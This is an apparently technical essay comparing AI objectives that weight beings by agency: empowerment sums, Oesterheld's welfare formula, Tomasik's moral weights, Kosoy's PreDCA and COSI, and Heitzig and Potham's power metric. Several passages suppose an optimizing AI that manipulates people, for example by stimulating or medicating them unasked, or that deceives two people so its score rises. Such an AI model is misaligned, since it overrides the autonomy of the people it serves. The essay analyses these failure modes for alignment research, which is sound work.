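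For example, take two groups of three cells, where each cell is on or off, so each group can hold eight patterns. The first group holds a "seeker", a pattern that tends to switch on a distant target cell. The second holds "rubble", a pattern with no particular effect. Two utility functions are possible, and they are equally likely at the start. One is 1 if the target comes on and 0 if it doesn't, and the other is always 0. A chooser who wants the target on picks the seeker with probability 0.86 and each of the other seven patterns with probability 0.02. A chooser who doesn't care picks each of the eight with probability 0.125.

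| Structure | Probability of wanting the target on | Probability of not caring | Welfare if the target comes on | Welfare if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.125) = 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Rubble | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.125) = 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0 |

The rubble counts for much less than the seeker, but it still contributes to the sum. If the chooser made fewer mistakes, picking each of the other seven patterns with probability 0.001, the rubble's welfare would fall to 0.008. It would reach zero only if the chooser never made mistakes.

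The constant also has to be 0. If the "don't care" function were always 1, the rubble would contribute 0.86 whatever happened to the target, and a world full of rubble would score very well.

Oesterheld acknowledges that no one can compute the formula, even for a simulated automaton. The sum over time steps may also be infinite or depend on the order of the terms, although two histories may still be comparable term by term.

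### Putting empowerment in place of utility

Replacing the utility u(h) with the structure's empowerment E gives

Σ over u of P(u | str@i) · E = E · Σ over u of P(u | str@i) = E

Empowerment doesn't depend on u, so the probabilities add up to 1 and disappear. This leaves the unweighted sum of every structure's empowerment, in which rivers and lamp switches count in full. Oesterheld's formula excludes meaningless structures through the constant utility function, and this substitution removes that exclusion.

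The rubble can have empowerment. Suppose we treat the eight patterns that its three cells could hold as its possible actions. If the automaton's rule never turns two different states of the world into the same next state, these eight actions lead to eight different futures, so the rubble has 3 bits of empowerment. The seeker also has 3 bits, as does any other group of three cells, because empowerment in such a world depends only on the number of cells.

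The rule determines everything that happens, so it isn't obvious that a pattern of cells can act. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) say that an entity acts if a different entity could have occupied the same cells, in the same surroundings, and looked different one step later. They note that random events could then count as actions. To rule these out, they rely on either the choice of which patterns count as entities, which is a membership list, or a test of goal-directedness, which is an agency score.

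A designer who wanted to avoid the list could use one minus the probability of not caring as the weight in J. The seeker would then contribute 0.87 × 3 = 2.6 bits and the rubble 0.14 × 3 = 0.4 bits. However, this weight would favour thermostats and other good tools, because someone who wanted their effects might well choose them. The causal test also favours such tools when it includes their designers.

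The utility functions u and 2u describe the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the sum, a problem that Oesterheld sets aside. Empowerment avoids this problem because it is measured in bits, which provide a common unit. But a lamp that can be on or off then has as many bits of empowerment as a patient deciding whether to have an operation, so the weight alone must make the patient's choice count for more.

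### A million lamps

Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison of histories, and that this is hard to check because no one can compute the formula. The same check is easy to do for J.

Suppose a hundred people each have a weight of 1, a million networked lamps each have a weight of 0.001, and each person and lamp has 1 bit of empowerment. The people contribute 100 to J and the lamps contribute 1,000. If the AI can't affect the lamps, they add the same 1,000 whatever action it takes, so they don't change its choice. But suppose a single software update would give every lamp a third setting, "dim". Each lamp's empowerment would rise from 1 bit to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, which would add 0.585 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 585 to J. Giving each person 5 more bits, or 32 times as many options, would add only 500, so the AI would choose the update.

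The arithmetic is the same if 0.001 is the probability that a lamp counts fully. Tomasik (2014), in *Do artificial reinforcement-learning agents matter morally?*, argues that even people who think consciousness is all-or-nothing should give some probability to simple learning programs having experiences that matter. But identical lamps presumably either all count or none do. So the AI would pass over a hundred people for an update that has a 99.9% chance of being worthless.

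### The case for very small weights

Another response is that simple systems do matter a little, but that a lamp should score far below 0.001. Brian Tomasik, who commented on Oesterheld's paper, has made the most detailed case for this in essays on the website Reducing Suffering. The essays are mainly about consciousness and moral importance, but one suggests that agency might also qualify something for moral consideration.

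Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, would give an "extremely tiny weight" to a thermostat's preference for 22.5 degrees. Animals and people can be seen as very complicated thermostats, using sensors and actions to keep themselves in balance. Tomasik thinks it is natural to count the thermostat's preference unless we require some minimum of thought or feeling.

Reducing Suffering's *Do video game characters matter morally* gives a series of cases with no obvious place to draw a line. Some enemies in *Super Mario Bros.* walk until they hit an obstacle and then turn round, much as a ball bounces. Others turn to face Mario and eventually chase him. Enemies in the shooting game *F.E.A.R.* search through possible actions for a plan that achieves their goal. Tomasik points out that anyone who cares about goal-directed behaviour in games should also consider search engines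 and the programs that plan database queries.

Tomasik would rather frustrate ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds, which puts a thermostat's weight below a ten-millionth of a mouse's. If the lamps had a weight of one ten-millionth, the update would add only 0.06 to J. But under the graded scores covered so far, a good thermostat gets about 0.5 or more. Tomasik's weights are so small because thermostats are simple, not because they are bad at pursuing goals. A designer who wanted such weights would have to add a separate factor for complexity.

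Very small weights can add up. Reducing Suffering's *Is there suffering in fundamental physics* estimates that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms. If each had 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's weight, together they would count as much as 10¹⁰ people, more than the Earth's population. Tomasik takes this seriously but suggests dividing resources among several causes rather than simply following the sum: perhaps 10% for higher animals, 25% for insects and similar creatures, 40% for future digital minds, and 25% for the most speculative possibilities, including physics.

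An AI could similarly have a fixed budget for each class of entity, so that lamps could never receive more than their share. But someone would have to sort the entities into classes, and an entity near a boundary could gain or lose a lot from a small change in its score.

Others dispute the starting point. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Luke Muehlhauser held that a system has moral weight only if it has certain features that interact in the right way. Tomasik replied that everything fits the concept of consciousness to some degree. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, agrees that no one can rule out suffering in bacteria or simple physical processes, but doubts that suffering is so widespread. If agency works as Muehlhauser thinks consciousness does, a lamp's weight should be exactly zero.

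### Minimum scores and steeper weights

A designer could get that zero by setting a minimum score, or could keep every weight above zero but make w steeper. The table compares these options for the lamps, which score 0.001, and a dog that scores 0.5.

| Weight function | Lamp's weight | Dog's weight | Added to J by the lamp update |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = a | 0.001 | 0.5 | 585 |
| w = a² | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
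| w = (a/0.6)², capped at 1 | 0.000003 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| w = a, but 0 below a score of 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Squaring the score solves the problem for a million lamps without a cutoff. The capped version also gives equal weights to the two hospital patients, who scored 0.9 and 0.6. But a billion lamps would bring back the original 585 under w = a², and enough low-scoring entities could overcome any fixed power. Tomasik puts the number of bacteria on Earth at about 10³⁰. If each scored 0.001 and had as much empowerment as a person, the designer would have to raise scores to the seventh power to keep the bacteria's total below that of 10¹⁰ people who scored 1. Without the cap, the seventh power would be close to a cutoff in practice, because the dog's weight would fall to 0.008 and the clear-headed patient would count 17 times as much as the confused one.

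A minimum score works for any number of entities below it, but it brings the cutoff back. The jump in weight from 0 to 0.01 would matter little for a single lamp, but lamps of the same model would all have about the same score, so a measurement error would affect all of them at once. The update would be worth nothing at a score of 0.0099 and about 5,900 at 0.0101. Letting the weight rise gradually from zero above the minimum, with w = (a − 0.01)/0.99, would keep the cutoff but reduce the second figure to 59.

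The minimum could apply to the benefit instead of the score. Tomasik discusses the view that tiny pains, such as pinpricks, don't add up to anything serious. On this view, it matters whether the threshold applies before or after multiplying by the weight. Tomasik prefers to apply it before, because a simple creature's suffering may be extreme by its own standards, and would never count if it were multiplied by a small weight first. In J, ignoring gains below half a bit wouldn't exclude the lamps, which gain 0.585 bits each. Ignoring weighted gains below 0.01 would exclude them, because a lamp would need to gain 10 bits to count. But the AI would also ignore a gain of 0.009 bits for each of a million people.

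### One nurse, eight systems

A sum over every structure also counts the same person many times. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, gives the example of a body plus one cubic centimetre of air in front of the forehead. This is a different physical system from the body alone but contains essentially the same individual.

Oesterheld's probabilities don't remove such copies. If the air has no bearing on any goal, then for every u

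P(body and air | u) = P(body | u) · P(air)

The factor P(air) also appears in the denominator of Bayes' theorem, so it cancels. The body with the air therefore has the same probable preferences and the same welfare as the body alone. The sum counts the body with the air as another person, even though a patch of air by itself would add little to the sum.

Smaller structures get more copies because more cells are left over to combine them with. In an otherwise meaningless world of 20 cells, a structure of 10 cells appears in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, including the structure by itself, while a structure of 3 cells appears in 2¹⁷ = 131,072. Overlap can therefore make trivial agents dominate the sum even more.

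Suppose a nurse carries a phone, a badge and a pen. J counts the nurse alone and the nurse combined with any of these objects, which makes eight structures. If each structure scores 0.9 and gains 1 bit when a door is unlocked, unlocking the door adds 7.2 to J. It would add only 0.9 for a patient who has the same score but carries nothing, so the AI would favour people with more possessions.

The hospital that employs the nurse may also count, since it pursues goals of its own. Tomasik finds it slightly odd to count a corporation as well as the people in it, and doesn't currently care about corporations separately, but is unsure whether that view would hold up. The hospital can do things that no single nurse can, such as opening a new ward, so it isn't just a copy of the nurse, as the nurse with the pen is.

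Tomasik considers several solutions and finds none satisfactory. Counting only the smallest systems might mean counting neurons or atoms instead of people, and counting only the largest would leave only the whole universe. A more promising idea is to count the smallest system that fits a template for the relevant kind of mind, which would exclude the air and the pen. But a designer would then need a cutoff for parts instead of entities, to decide how much a part must contribute to belong to the system. This might be hard to decide for a prosthetic hand or a hearing aid.

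A strict rule against overlap also brings back a cutoff. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, has such a rule, and *Mind is uncountable* notes that the theory's creators accept the discontinuity it causes. Suppose J counted only the highest-scoring system in any overlapping group. If a hospital scored 0.89 and each of its 200 nurses scored 0.90, J would count the nurses but not the hospital. If the hospital's score rose to 0.91, all 200 nurses would drop out of the sum.

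Dividing the weight among near-copies would avoid this jump. Each of the nurse's eight combinations would get an eighth of the weight, so the door would be worth 0.9 again. The hospital has little in common with any one nurse, so it would keep almost all its weight. But the designer would need a measure of how similar two overlapping systems are, and the AI would still have to search an enormous number of combinations.

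For now, Tomasik picks out the most noticeable levels of organization, identifies the individuals at each level, weights them by how sentient they seem, and adds them up. For J, this could mean counting the patients, the nurses, a visitor's dog and perhaps the hospital. This is practical, but it requires the list of candidates that Oesterheld's formula was meant to avoid. People would still have to choose the entries before the agency score could set each entry's weight.

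## Kosoy's PreDCA: score candidates, select the user, fix the choice in the past

PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), which Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2022, is a plan for an AI that finds its own beneficiaries in a model of the physical world, without a hand-written list of candidates. As in J, the AI gives each candidate a graded agency score, but it then uses the scores to help select one person or a small group, and only those selected count.

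The AI would infer what the selected person wants and maximize that, which requires the guesswork that empowerment avoids. J doesn't need the inferred goals, but it could use the score, the method for finding agents, and the rule that settles who counts before the AI exists.

### How many random policies do as well?

The score compares an agent's policy with policies picked at random. For a goal U,

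g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr over π from ξ of [ U(π) ≥ U(G*) ]

Here G is the agent's program, G* is the policy it carries out, and π is a random policy from some baseline distribution ξ. U(π) measures how well the goal would turn out if π controlled the agent's actions instead. The idea comes from Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, who use a version of g to measure intelligence. To get an agency score, PreDCA subtracts the complexity of the goal:

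agency = max over U of [ g(G | U) − K(U) ]

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U.

Suppose a patient makes ten left-or-right turns on the way to the garden, and no other sequence of turns gets there as quickly. A random sequence does as well with probability 1/1,024, so g is 10 bits. If "get to the garden quickly" takes 6 bits to write down, that goal's score is 10 − 6 = 4. The goal "make exactly these ten turns" also has a g of 10 bits, but writing it down takes ten bits for the turns and perhaps two more to introduce the list, so its score is 10 − 12 = −2.

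Without the subtraction, the two goals would tie. The penalty lowers the scores of contrived goals, as in Orseau and colleagues' measure. Kosoy makes the probability of a goal proportional to 2^(g − K), so the garden is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely as the list to be what the patient wants.

### Act exactly like this brain

The penalty works on the list of turns because the list gets longer with every turn. A complete description of the patient's brain stays the same length, so with a long enough record, the goal "act exactly like this brain" could score best.

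For example, suppose the brain takes a million bits to describe, the patient's real goal takes 100, and random policies pick each option equally often. Each two-way choice then adds 1 bit to g for the brain goal, because only one option matches. For the real goal, each choice adds half a bit on average, if half the choices make no difference to it.

| Choices observed | Score for "act exactly like this brain" | Score for the real goal |
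|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0 | 499,900 |
| 2 million | 1,000,000 | 999,900 |
| 3 million | 2,000,000 | 1,499,900 |

PreDCA would then serve a useless goal. J would discard the goal but keep the inflated score. Like the patient, a lamp on a timer would get an inflated score. With a 50-bit program, it would score nearly 3 million bits after 3 million on-or-off choices.

Kosoy and Appel suggest a different baseline, in which random policies with shorter programs are more likely. The million-bit brain then has a probability of roughly 2^(−1,000,000), so g can't rise much above a million bits, however long the record gets. Subtracting K leaves about 0 for the brain goal.

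Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, develops this into the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), which searches for the best-fitting beliefs as well as the best-fitting goal. Apart from a constant, a policy's ADAM score can't exceed the length of its shortest program, so a lamp or thermostat would score far lower than a person. Tomasik needed a separate complexity factor to give thermostats tiny weights, but ADAM has one built in.

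The same limit causes trouble with powerful but simple programs. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader pointed out that a planner that searches through every option can be a very short program and so get a low score, even though it pursues its goal extremely well. Kosoy agreed and said this version of ADAM was only a toy model, and that a realistic one would also count the time programs take to run.

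These scores are in bits and have no upper limit, so a designer would have to convert them to weights between 0 and 1 before using them in J. PreDCA mostly avoids this problem because it uses the scores to compare candidates and to decide what counts as an agent.

### From running programs to a user

In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that the standard theory of AI agents describes the world entirely through the agent's own observations. Within that theory, it makes no sense to talk about what happened before the agent existed. An AI following PreDCA would instead consider descriptions of the world from a bird's-eye view and search each one for the place where its own code is running.

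PreDCA treats people and animals as programs too, so the AI would find other agents in a similar way. The AI tests whether the world is running a program by considering what would change if the program's output were different. Suppose the light in a ward would be on with probability 0.9 if a program's output were 0, and with probability 0.3 if it were 1. The two predictions overlap by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A result of Kosoy and Appel's implies that the program is running with probability at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

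The method gives only a lower bound, because a more detailed description of the ward might reveal traces of programs that a coarser description missed. The AI could therefore become sure that a nurse was present, but it could not rule out an agent in a rock.

Next the AI looks for precursors, which are agents that could have acted differently and so prevented its code from running. Examples include the person who pressed the start button, a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded Earth beforehand. Infinitely many programs would produce any given precursor's behaviour, so the AI picks the one with the highest agency score. That program also predicts what the precursor would do in situations that never came up.

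The classification step removes most precursors. In the 2022 version, a rough classifier keeps humans and ignores animals and earlier AI systems. If it finds a precursor that is clearly none of these, the AI rejects that whole description of the world, for reasons explained below.

To pick out the user, Kosoy suggested looking for the nearest agent. The AI imagines acting at random and calculates the mutual information between its actions and what each agent observes soon afterwards. This is the same kind of quantity as I(A; S′) in the definition of empowerment, except that the actions are the AI's own and the purpose is to find out who is close by.

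Finally, the AI combines the utility functions of the users it has identified. In one version, it chooses what to do by a vote among descriptions of the world, each weighted by its prior probability. These weights reflect the AI's confidence in each description, not anyone's degree of agency. A hospital dog's utility function is left out whether the dog scores 0.5 or 0.9 on J's scale, because the classifier has already excluded it. So PreDCA has a graded agency score but still uses a binary rule to decide who counts as a user, and in 2022 Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier.

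### The user as they were

Kosoy defines the user as the person who existed before the AI did. If the AI later changed what that person wanted, it would still have to serve the original goals. It also couldn't add or remove beneficiaries, since it can't affect what was running before it started. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says this leaves "no perverse incentive to modify the user".

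The same approach would work for the weights in J. If J used an animal's score from the day before the AI started, the AI would gain nothing by making the animal look more purposeful. The AI could still correct a mistaken estimate of that score as it learned more about what the animal had been like that day.

A reader of one summary of PreDCA worried that other people could still mislead the AI by erasing evidence about the past or planting false evidence, such as an altered photograph. Martín Soto, who wrote the summary, replied that tampering leaves physical traces, which a sufficiently capable AI would notice. The reader wasn't convinced that enough traces would always survive.

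### People born too late

Fixing the beneficiaries in the past is a bigger problem under empowerment than under PreDCA. If the user wants their future grandchildren to have good lives, a PreDCA AI will look after the grandchildren because it serves the user's goals. J doesn't depend on anyone's goals, so the user's wishes for their grandchildren can't affect it. Everyone born after the AI started would have a weight of 0 for life, like the bystander in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

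People already alive would keep weights that no longer fit them. A toddler who scored 0.3 the day before the AI started would still have a weight of 0.3 at forty, a third of the weight of a neighbour who had scored 0.9. The hospital patient who scored 0.6 while confused after an operation would keep that weight after recovering. The fixed weight would protect someone who later develops dementia, though, because their weight wouldn't fall with their score.

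Weighting empowerment also raises the question of who inherits a weight. A utility function can still guide an AI after its owner has died, but empowerment requires somebody who can act now. A nurse who grows older is clearly the same nurse, but it is less clear what should happen to the weight of a company that splits in two or a program that someone copies a thousand times.

A designer could fix a rule in advance instead of a set of scores, such as giving every human born later a weight of 1. This would include the grandchildren. But it would again be a membership list, and the AI could raise J by causing more births.

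### Soto's objections and Kosoy's thresholds

In a critique of PreDCA, Soto raised the related worry that an AI that fixes on the values of a few present-day people might preserve their biases along with their considered views. Kosoy replied that she doesn't consider this lock-in a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her position, Kosoy wants the AI to maximize her current preferences, which may include the long-term flourishing of humanity. An empowerment objective would have less of this problem, because it fixes whose options matter but leaves people free to change what they do with them.

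Soto also doubted the test for whether a computer is running a given program. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in some mathematical theory. Another simulates a human who gets an electric shock, and screams, if and only if the theory contains a contradiction. Anyone who knows the first program's answer also knows whether the simulated human would scream, so a computer running only the first program might seem to contain a suffering human. Soto accepted Kosoy's reply that a real or simulated human would produce many other outputs along the way, which the test wouldn't find in a computer that was only searching for contradictions.

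Soto worried most about the search for the user. An AI that favours simple descriptions of the world might believe it lives in a simulation, if the simulation is simpler to describe than the real universe. Whoever was running the simulation could then look like a precursor and become the user. PreDCA therefore rejects descriptions with strange precursors, but Soto thought simulators could resemble humans so closely that no rough classifier would catch them all.

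Kosoy replied that she no longer thought the AI needed a model of human psychology to do this. Any agent in a sufficiently tight causal loop with the AI, meaning that each quickly perceives what the other does, would count as a user. The AI would discard any description of the world that contained several users or none. Soto asked whether a simulator could move inside the threshold and push the real user out. Kosoy thought not, because a convincing simulation has to reproduce the AI and the user responding to each other, so it can't loosen their loop. Soto suggested that tiny changes, in places the AI hadn't yet examined, might slow the signals down. Kosoy answered that a user whose signals arrived slightly late would still be inside the threshold.

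This defence depends on a wide gap between the user and everyone else, which is plausible when the user is alone in a room with the AI. A hospital would have no such gap. If two nurses shared the AI's terminal, both would be inside any reasonable threshold, and the AI would discard every accurate description of the ward.

Kosoy was more concerned about a different threshold, because a simulation might contain a copy of the user too crude to count as an agent. She thought the definition of an agent might have to include crude copies, or that any copy good enough to fool the AI might be an agent anyway. Broadening the definition would also make J count more lamps and thermostats as agents.

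### Computational superimitation

Kosoy later renamed the proposal physicalist superimitation, and then computational superimitation (COSI). To superimitate someone is to pursue their goals much more effectively than they do. For each description of the world, the AI identifies all the agents, picks out the user and infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across all descriptions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests adding a round of bargaining between the possible users, so that the AI doesn't just average their goals.

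The basic version has a single user. Kosoy warns that the designers would have to set the ADAM threshold correctly and keep other agents out of the room. Otherwise they would risk an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which an insect gets into a teleportation machine with its inventor. She leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader, but speculates that it may be unnecessary because the AI might arrange cooperation among all the agents who could have affected its creation.

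In 2023, Kosoy described the proposal as informal and fairly speculative. In the comments, Marcus Ogren, Kosoy's spouse, called it promising but thought it mattered mainly as a proof of concept and expected better ideas to follow.

Kosoy has since said that she and her research group, CORAL, hope to build a superintelligent AI based on COSI or a descendant of it. They would first want a much more developed theory, and evidence for its assumptions from other sciences and from small working models. Even then, they would go ahead only if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. They support a global moratorium that would apply to them too. Without one, they don't promise to wait for an academic consensus, which Kosoy expects will never come.

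## Equal weights for people: the Heitzig and Potham objective with agency weights added

Kosoy left the step from one user to a group as an exercise. Heitzig and Potham start with a group, and much of their mathematics combines many people's power into one number for an AI to raise. They gave a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), and in their 2026 paper they derive most of the formulas from axioms. The group includes only humans, all counted equally. Their objective is the most developed of its kind for several people, so it is a good case for seeing how agency weights would affect people.

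### From goals to bits

The AI has a model of the world and a model of how each person would behave if they had a given goal. A goal is any set of situations that someone might want, such as being on the ward. For each possible goal g, the AI computes

C_g(s) = 1 if the goal holds in state s, and otherwise γ · (the average of C_g over the next states)

where γ is slightly below 1, and C_g is 0 if everything ends with the goal unmet. C_g is therefore the chance that the person would attain g if they wanted it, with a discount for delay. A person's power is

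I = log₂ Σ over goals g of C_g^ζ

Someone who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, which matches the channel capacity for perfect control. The exponent ζ must be above 1 so that two certain outcomes count for more than two coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2.

The table shows what this does for the person with four buttons and four doors, ignoring delay.

| Chance of getting through the door they want | Channel capacity (bits) | I (bits) |
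|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 2 | 1.36 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 25% (pressing at random) | 2 | −2 |

The buttons work perfectly in every row, so the channel capacity stays at 2 bits, but I falls as the person makes more mistakes. One reason to choose ζ = 2 is that random pressing then scores as far below zero as full control scores above it.

### Combining people

The power of the whole group at one moment is

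P = −log₂ Σ over people h of 2^(−ξ · I_h)

The AI tries to minimize the sum. With ξ = 1, someone with four certain options adds 1/4 to it, someone with two adds 1/2, and someone with one adds 1. Larger values of ξ make the AI focus more on the people with the least power. Another formula combines P over time and across uncertain futures, penalizing power that fluctuates or is uncertain.

Three of the axioms behind P matter most here. Anonymity requires P to depend only on how many people have each level of power, not on who they are. Inequality aversion requires P to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, as long as the first stays at least as powerful as the second. Disempowerment focus requires P to stay the same when an all-powerful person joins the group, because such a person needs nothing.

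Another axiom requires that discounting everyone's chances by the same factor not change which of two situations is better. Once P is a sum of separate terms for each person, this axiom allows the terms only to grow exponentially with I, rise in a straight line, or level off. The straight line gives the plain sum of everyone's bits, as in J. Inequality aversion rules out the first two options, so the terms must level off.

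Suppose a nurse has 3 bits and a patient has 1, and the AI can give one more bit to either of them. The plain sum rises by 1 in both cases. With ξ = 1, P rises by 0.74 if the patient gets the bit and by 0.15 if the nurse does.

The formula also protects a person's last choice. Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each, and the AI considers taking away one person's bit to give the k others more. The sum starts at (k + 1) · 2^(−ξ). Afterwards, the person who lost out adds 1 by themselves, and the others still add something, however powerful they become. So the trade always lowers P if (k + 1) · 2^(−ξ) ≤ 1, which gives

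k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, the value chosen in the 2025 paper, the AI can't justify taking someone's last choice by anything it does for one other person. With ξ = 2, it can't justify this by anything it does for three others, and ξ = 33 would extend the limit to everyone else on Earth. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may seem extreme, but compare it to the idea that each individual has some minimal rights.

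The protection applies only when the others already have a choice. With ξ = 2, if one person has 1 bit and another has none, the AI can raise P by taking the first person's bit and giving the second person 2 bits. This lowers the sum from 1.25 to 1.06.

The objective still allows ordinary trades between people. At ξ = 1, the AI may take one option from a person who has many if it gives at least two to someone with the same number, or at least five to someone with twice as many.

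So far this is nearly all theory. The simulation in the 2025 paper had only one person, who was behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and got out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This result supports the measure I, but a simulation with one person can't test how the AI would divide power among several.

### Adding the weights

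The simplest way to add agency weights is to multiply each person's term:

P = −log₂ Σ over people h of w_h · 2^(−ξ · I_h)

Adding agency weights breaks anonymity. In the hospital example, the clear-headed patient has a weight of 0.9 and the confused patient has a weight of 0.6. If one of them has 3 bits and the other has 1, then with equal weights and ξ = 1, P is 0.68 whichever patient has more. With the agency weights, P is 1.28 if the clear-headed patient has the 3 bits and 0.93 if the confused patient does. The weighted formula can satisfy at most a weaker axiom, under which people with equal scores are interchangeable.

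The weight can also be written as a bonus in bits:

w · 2^(−ξ · I) = 2^(−ξ · (I + b)), where b = −log₂(w) / ξ

For w = 0.2 and ξ = 2, b is 1.16 bits. The AI treats a person with that weight as if they had 1.16 bits more power than they do, and so needed less help, and it treats a person with a weight of 0 as if they were all-powerful.

The last-choice protection weakens in proportion. If the person who would lose their bit has weight w and the others have weight 1, the sum starts at (w + k) · 2^(−ξ) and ends above w, so the bound becomes

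k ≤ w · (2^ξ − 1)

| Weight | Bound at ξ = 1 | Bound at ξ = 2 | Bound at ξ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 13.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

A bound below 1 gives no protection even against a single other person. At ξ = 1, the bound is below 1 for anyone whose weight is less than 1, including the clear-headed patient. At ξ = 2, it is below 1 for anyone whose weight is less than one third.

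For example, suppose a care home resident has a weight of 0.2 and can still decide only whether their door is open or shut. At ξ = 2, the AI could raise P by taking that decision away if this let a neighbour with a weight of 1 go from two options to four, because the sum would fall from 0.30 to about 0.26. With equal weights of 1, the sum would rise from 0.5 to about 1.06, and no gain to the neighbour could make up for the resident's loss.

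A designer could raise ξ to compensate. At ξ = 4, someone with a weight of 0.2 has the same protection that everyone had at ξ = 2 with equal weights. But people with a weight of 1 would then have five times as much protection, and no value of ξ helps someone whose weight is 0.

### Whose choices look inconsistent

Economists have measured something close to an agency score in many people by checking whether each person's choices fit any consistent set of preferences. For instance, someone who picks X over Z and Z over Y shouldn't then pick Y over X. Choi, Kariv and colleagues use the degree of consistency to measure decision-making quality, and argue that choices that don't maximize any utility function can't be considered purposeful. A designer looking for a ready-made agency weight might well pick such a test.

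Agency weights would disadvantage small children and old people. Berry, Harbaugh and Krause, in *Garp for kids*, found that 7-year-olds chose less consistently than 11-year-olds, who did as well as college students. The 7-year-olds still did considerably better than chance, so their weights would be reduced but well above zero. Kariv and Silverman (2015), in *Sources of Lower Financial Decision-making Ability at Older Ages*, report that economic rationality in their experiment was lower at older ages, and found no evidence that poor health was an important reason.

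With memory loss, the problem is mostly that choices become noisier. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* compared patients with amnesia to healthy people. The patients' choices clearly followed their own ratings of the items, but less consistently. MEG would give them lower scores for this inconsistency, although their preferences were as definite as anyone else's. *Shared decision‐making on a ‘life‐and‐care plan’ in long‐term care facilities* cites research in which people with dementia still gave fairly stable answers about their preferences after they had become worse at answering factual questions.

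However, a score based on a standard axiom of rationality could rank some dementia patients above healthy people. Under this axiom, a person's choice between two gambles shouldn't change when an outcome that the gambles share changes. Healthy people violate it in the Allais paradox, but Bertoux, Cova and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox*, found that patients with this form of dementia don't. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that a worm picks its food as if it were maximizing utility, but notes that such consistency doesn't show that an animal reasons.

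A person may not even have a single level of consistency to measure. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compared how consistent people were in their supermarket purchases and in experiments about risk, and found no correlation between the two scores. Someone's weight, and with it the protection of their last choice, could therefore depend on which kind of choice the AI had observed.

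### Counting competence twice

The AI already takes competence into account when it computes I, because C_g depends on how reliably the person acts on a goal. The usual model for this is a Boltzmann policy, which has the same form as the policies in MEG. If one of k options is what the person wants, they pick it with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β, the competence parameter in MEG, is here called the rationality parameter.

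This gives the AI a sensible reason not to overwhelm people. Heitzig and Potham show that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For someone with β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six options, which give 1.09 bits, compared with 0.63 for two options and 0.65 for twenty. An AI that maximized channel capacity would keep adding options, since twenty reliable ones give 4.3 bits by that measure.

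An agency weight would count competence a second time. If a designer used I in J instead of E, both factors would fall as a person became less competent. A person who ends up with the better of two options 80% of the time has an I of 0.36 bits and a normalized MEG weight of 0.28, so they would contribute 0.10. A perfectly reliable person with the same two options would contribute 1.

In P, inequality aversion favors the less reliable person, who has less power, but the agency weight reverses that priority. With ξ = 2 and before weighting, one extra bit lowers the sum by 0.46 if it goes to the less reliable person and by 0.19 if it goes to the reliable person. The less reliable person's weight of 0.28 reduces the 0.46 to 0.13, so the AI helps the reliable person instead.

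This is probably the strongest technical argument against weighting people by agency in this objective.

### An incentive to make people more rational

A person's β can vary with their situation. For example, someone may choose badly after a night without sleep. Both papers note that an AI using such a model has an incentive to choose states in which people's β is higher.

The incentive can be strong. For someone with β = 1, two options are worth 0.10 bits and three are worth about zero. Raising β to 2 increases the value of two options to 0.63 bits. So the AI gains more by helping a tired or confused person choose well than by giving them more options.

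Heitzig and Potham can welcome this because they want the AI to reduce uncertainty, share information and improve human cognition. A hospital AI could label the doors clearly, reduce noise at night, or wait until a patient is fully awake before asking for consent. These measures help the patient get what they want, whatever that is.

An AI could also get the same gain in worse ways. *Focal stimulation of the temporoparietal junction improves rationality in prosocial decision-making* reports that participants who received one type of electrical brain stimulation made the fewest inconsistent choices. An AI that only counted bits would have a reason to stimulate or medicate people who hadn't asked for it. It might also steer people away from falling in love, grieving or having a baby, since these can make someone's decisions erratic for months. A designer could remove the incentive by holding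 β constant in the calculation, but then the AI would gain nothing from making choices easier to understand.

People with a high β can also have false beliefs. In one of the 2025 examples, two fully rational people each decide whether to cooperate. If they predict each other correctly, one is certain to reach their goal and the other has a one-in-three chance. If each wrongly expects the other to defect, both cooperate, and each has a three-in-four chance. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the sum is 10 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. The AI would mislead them both because it minimizes this sum.

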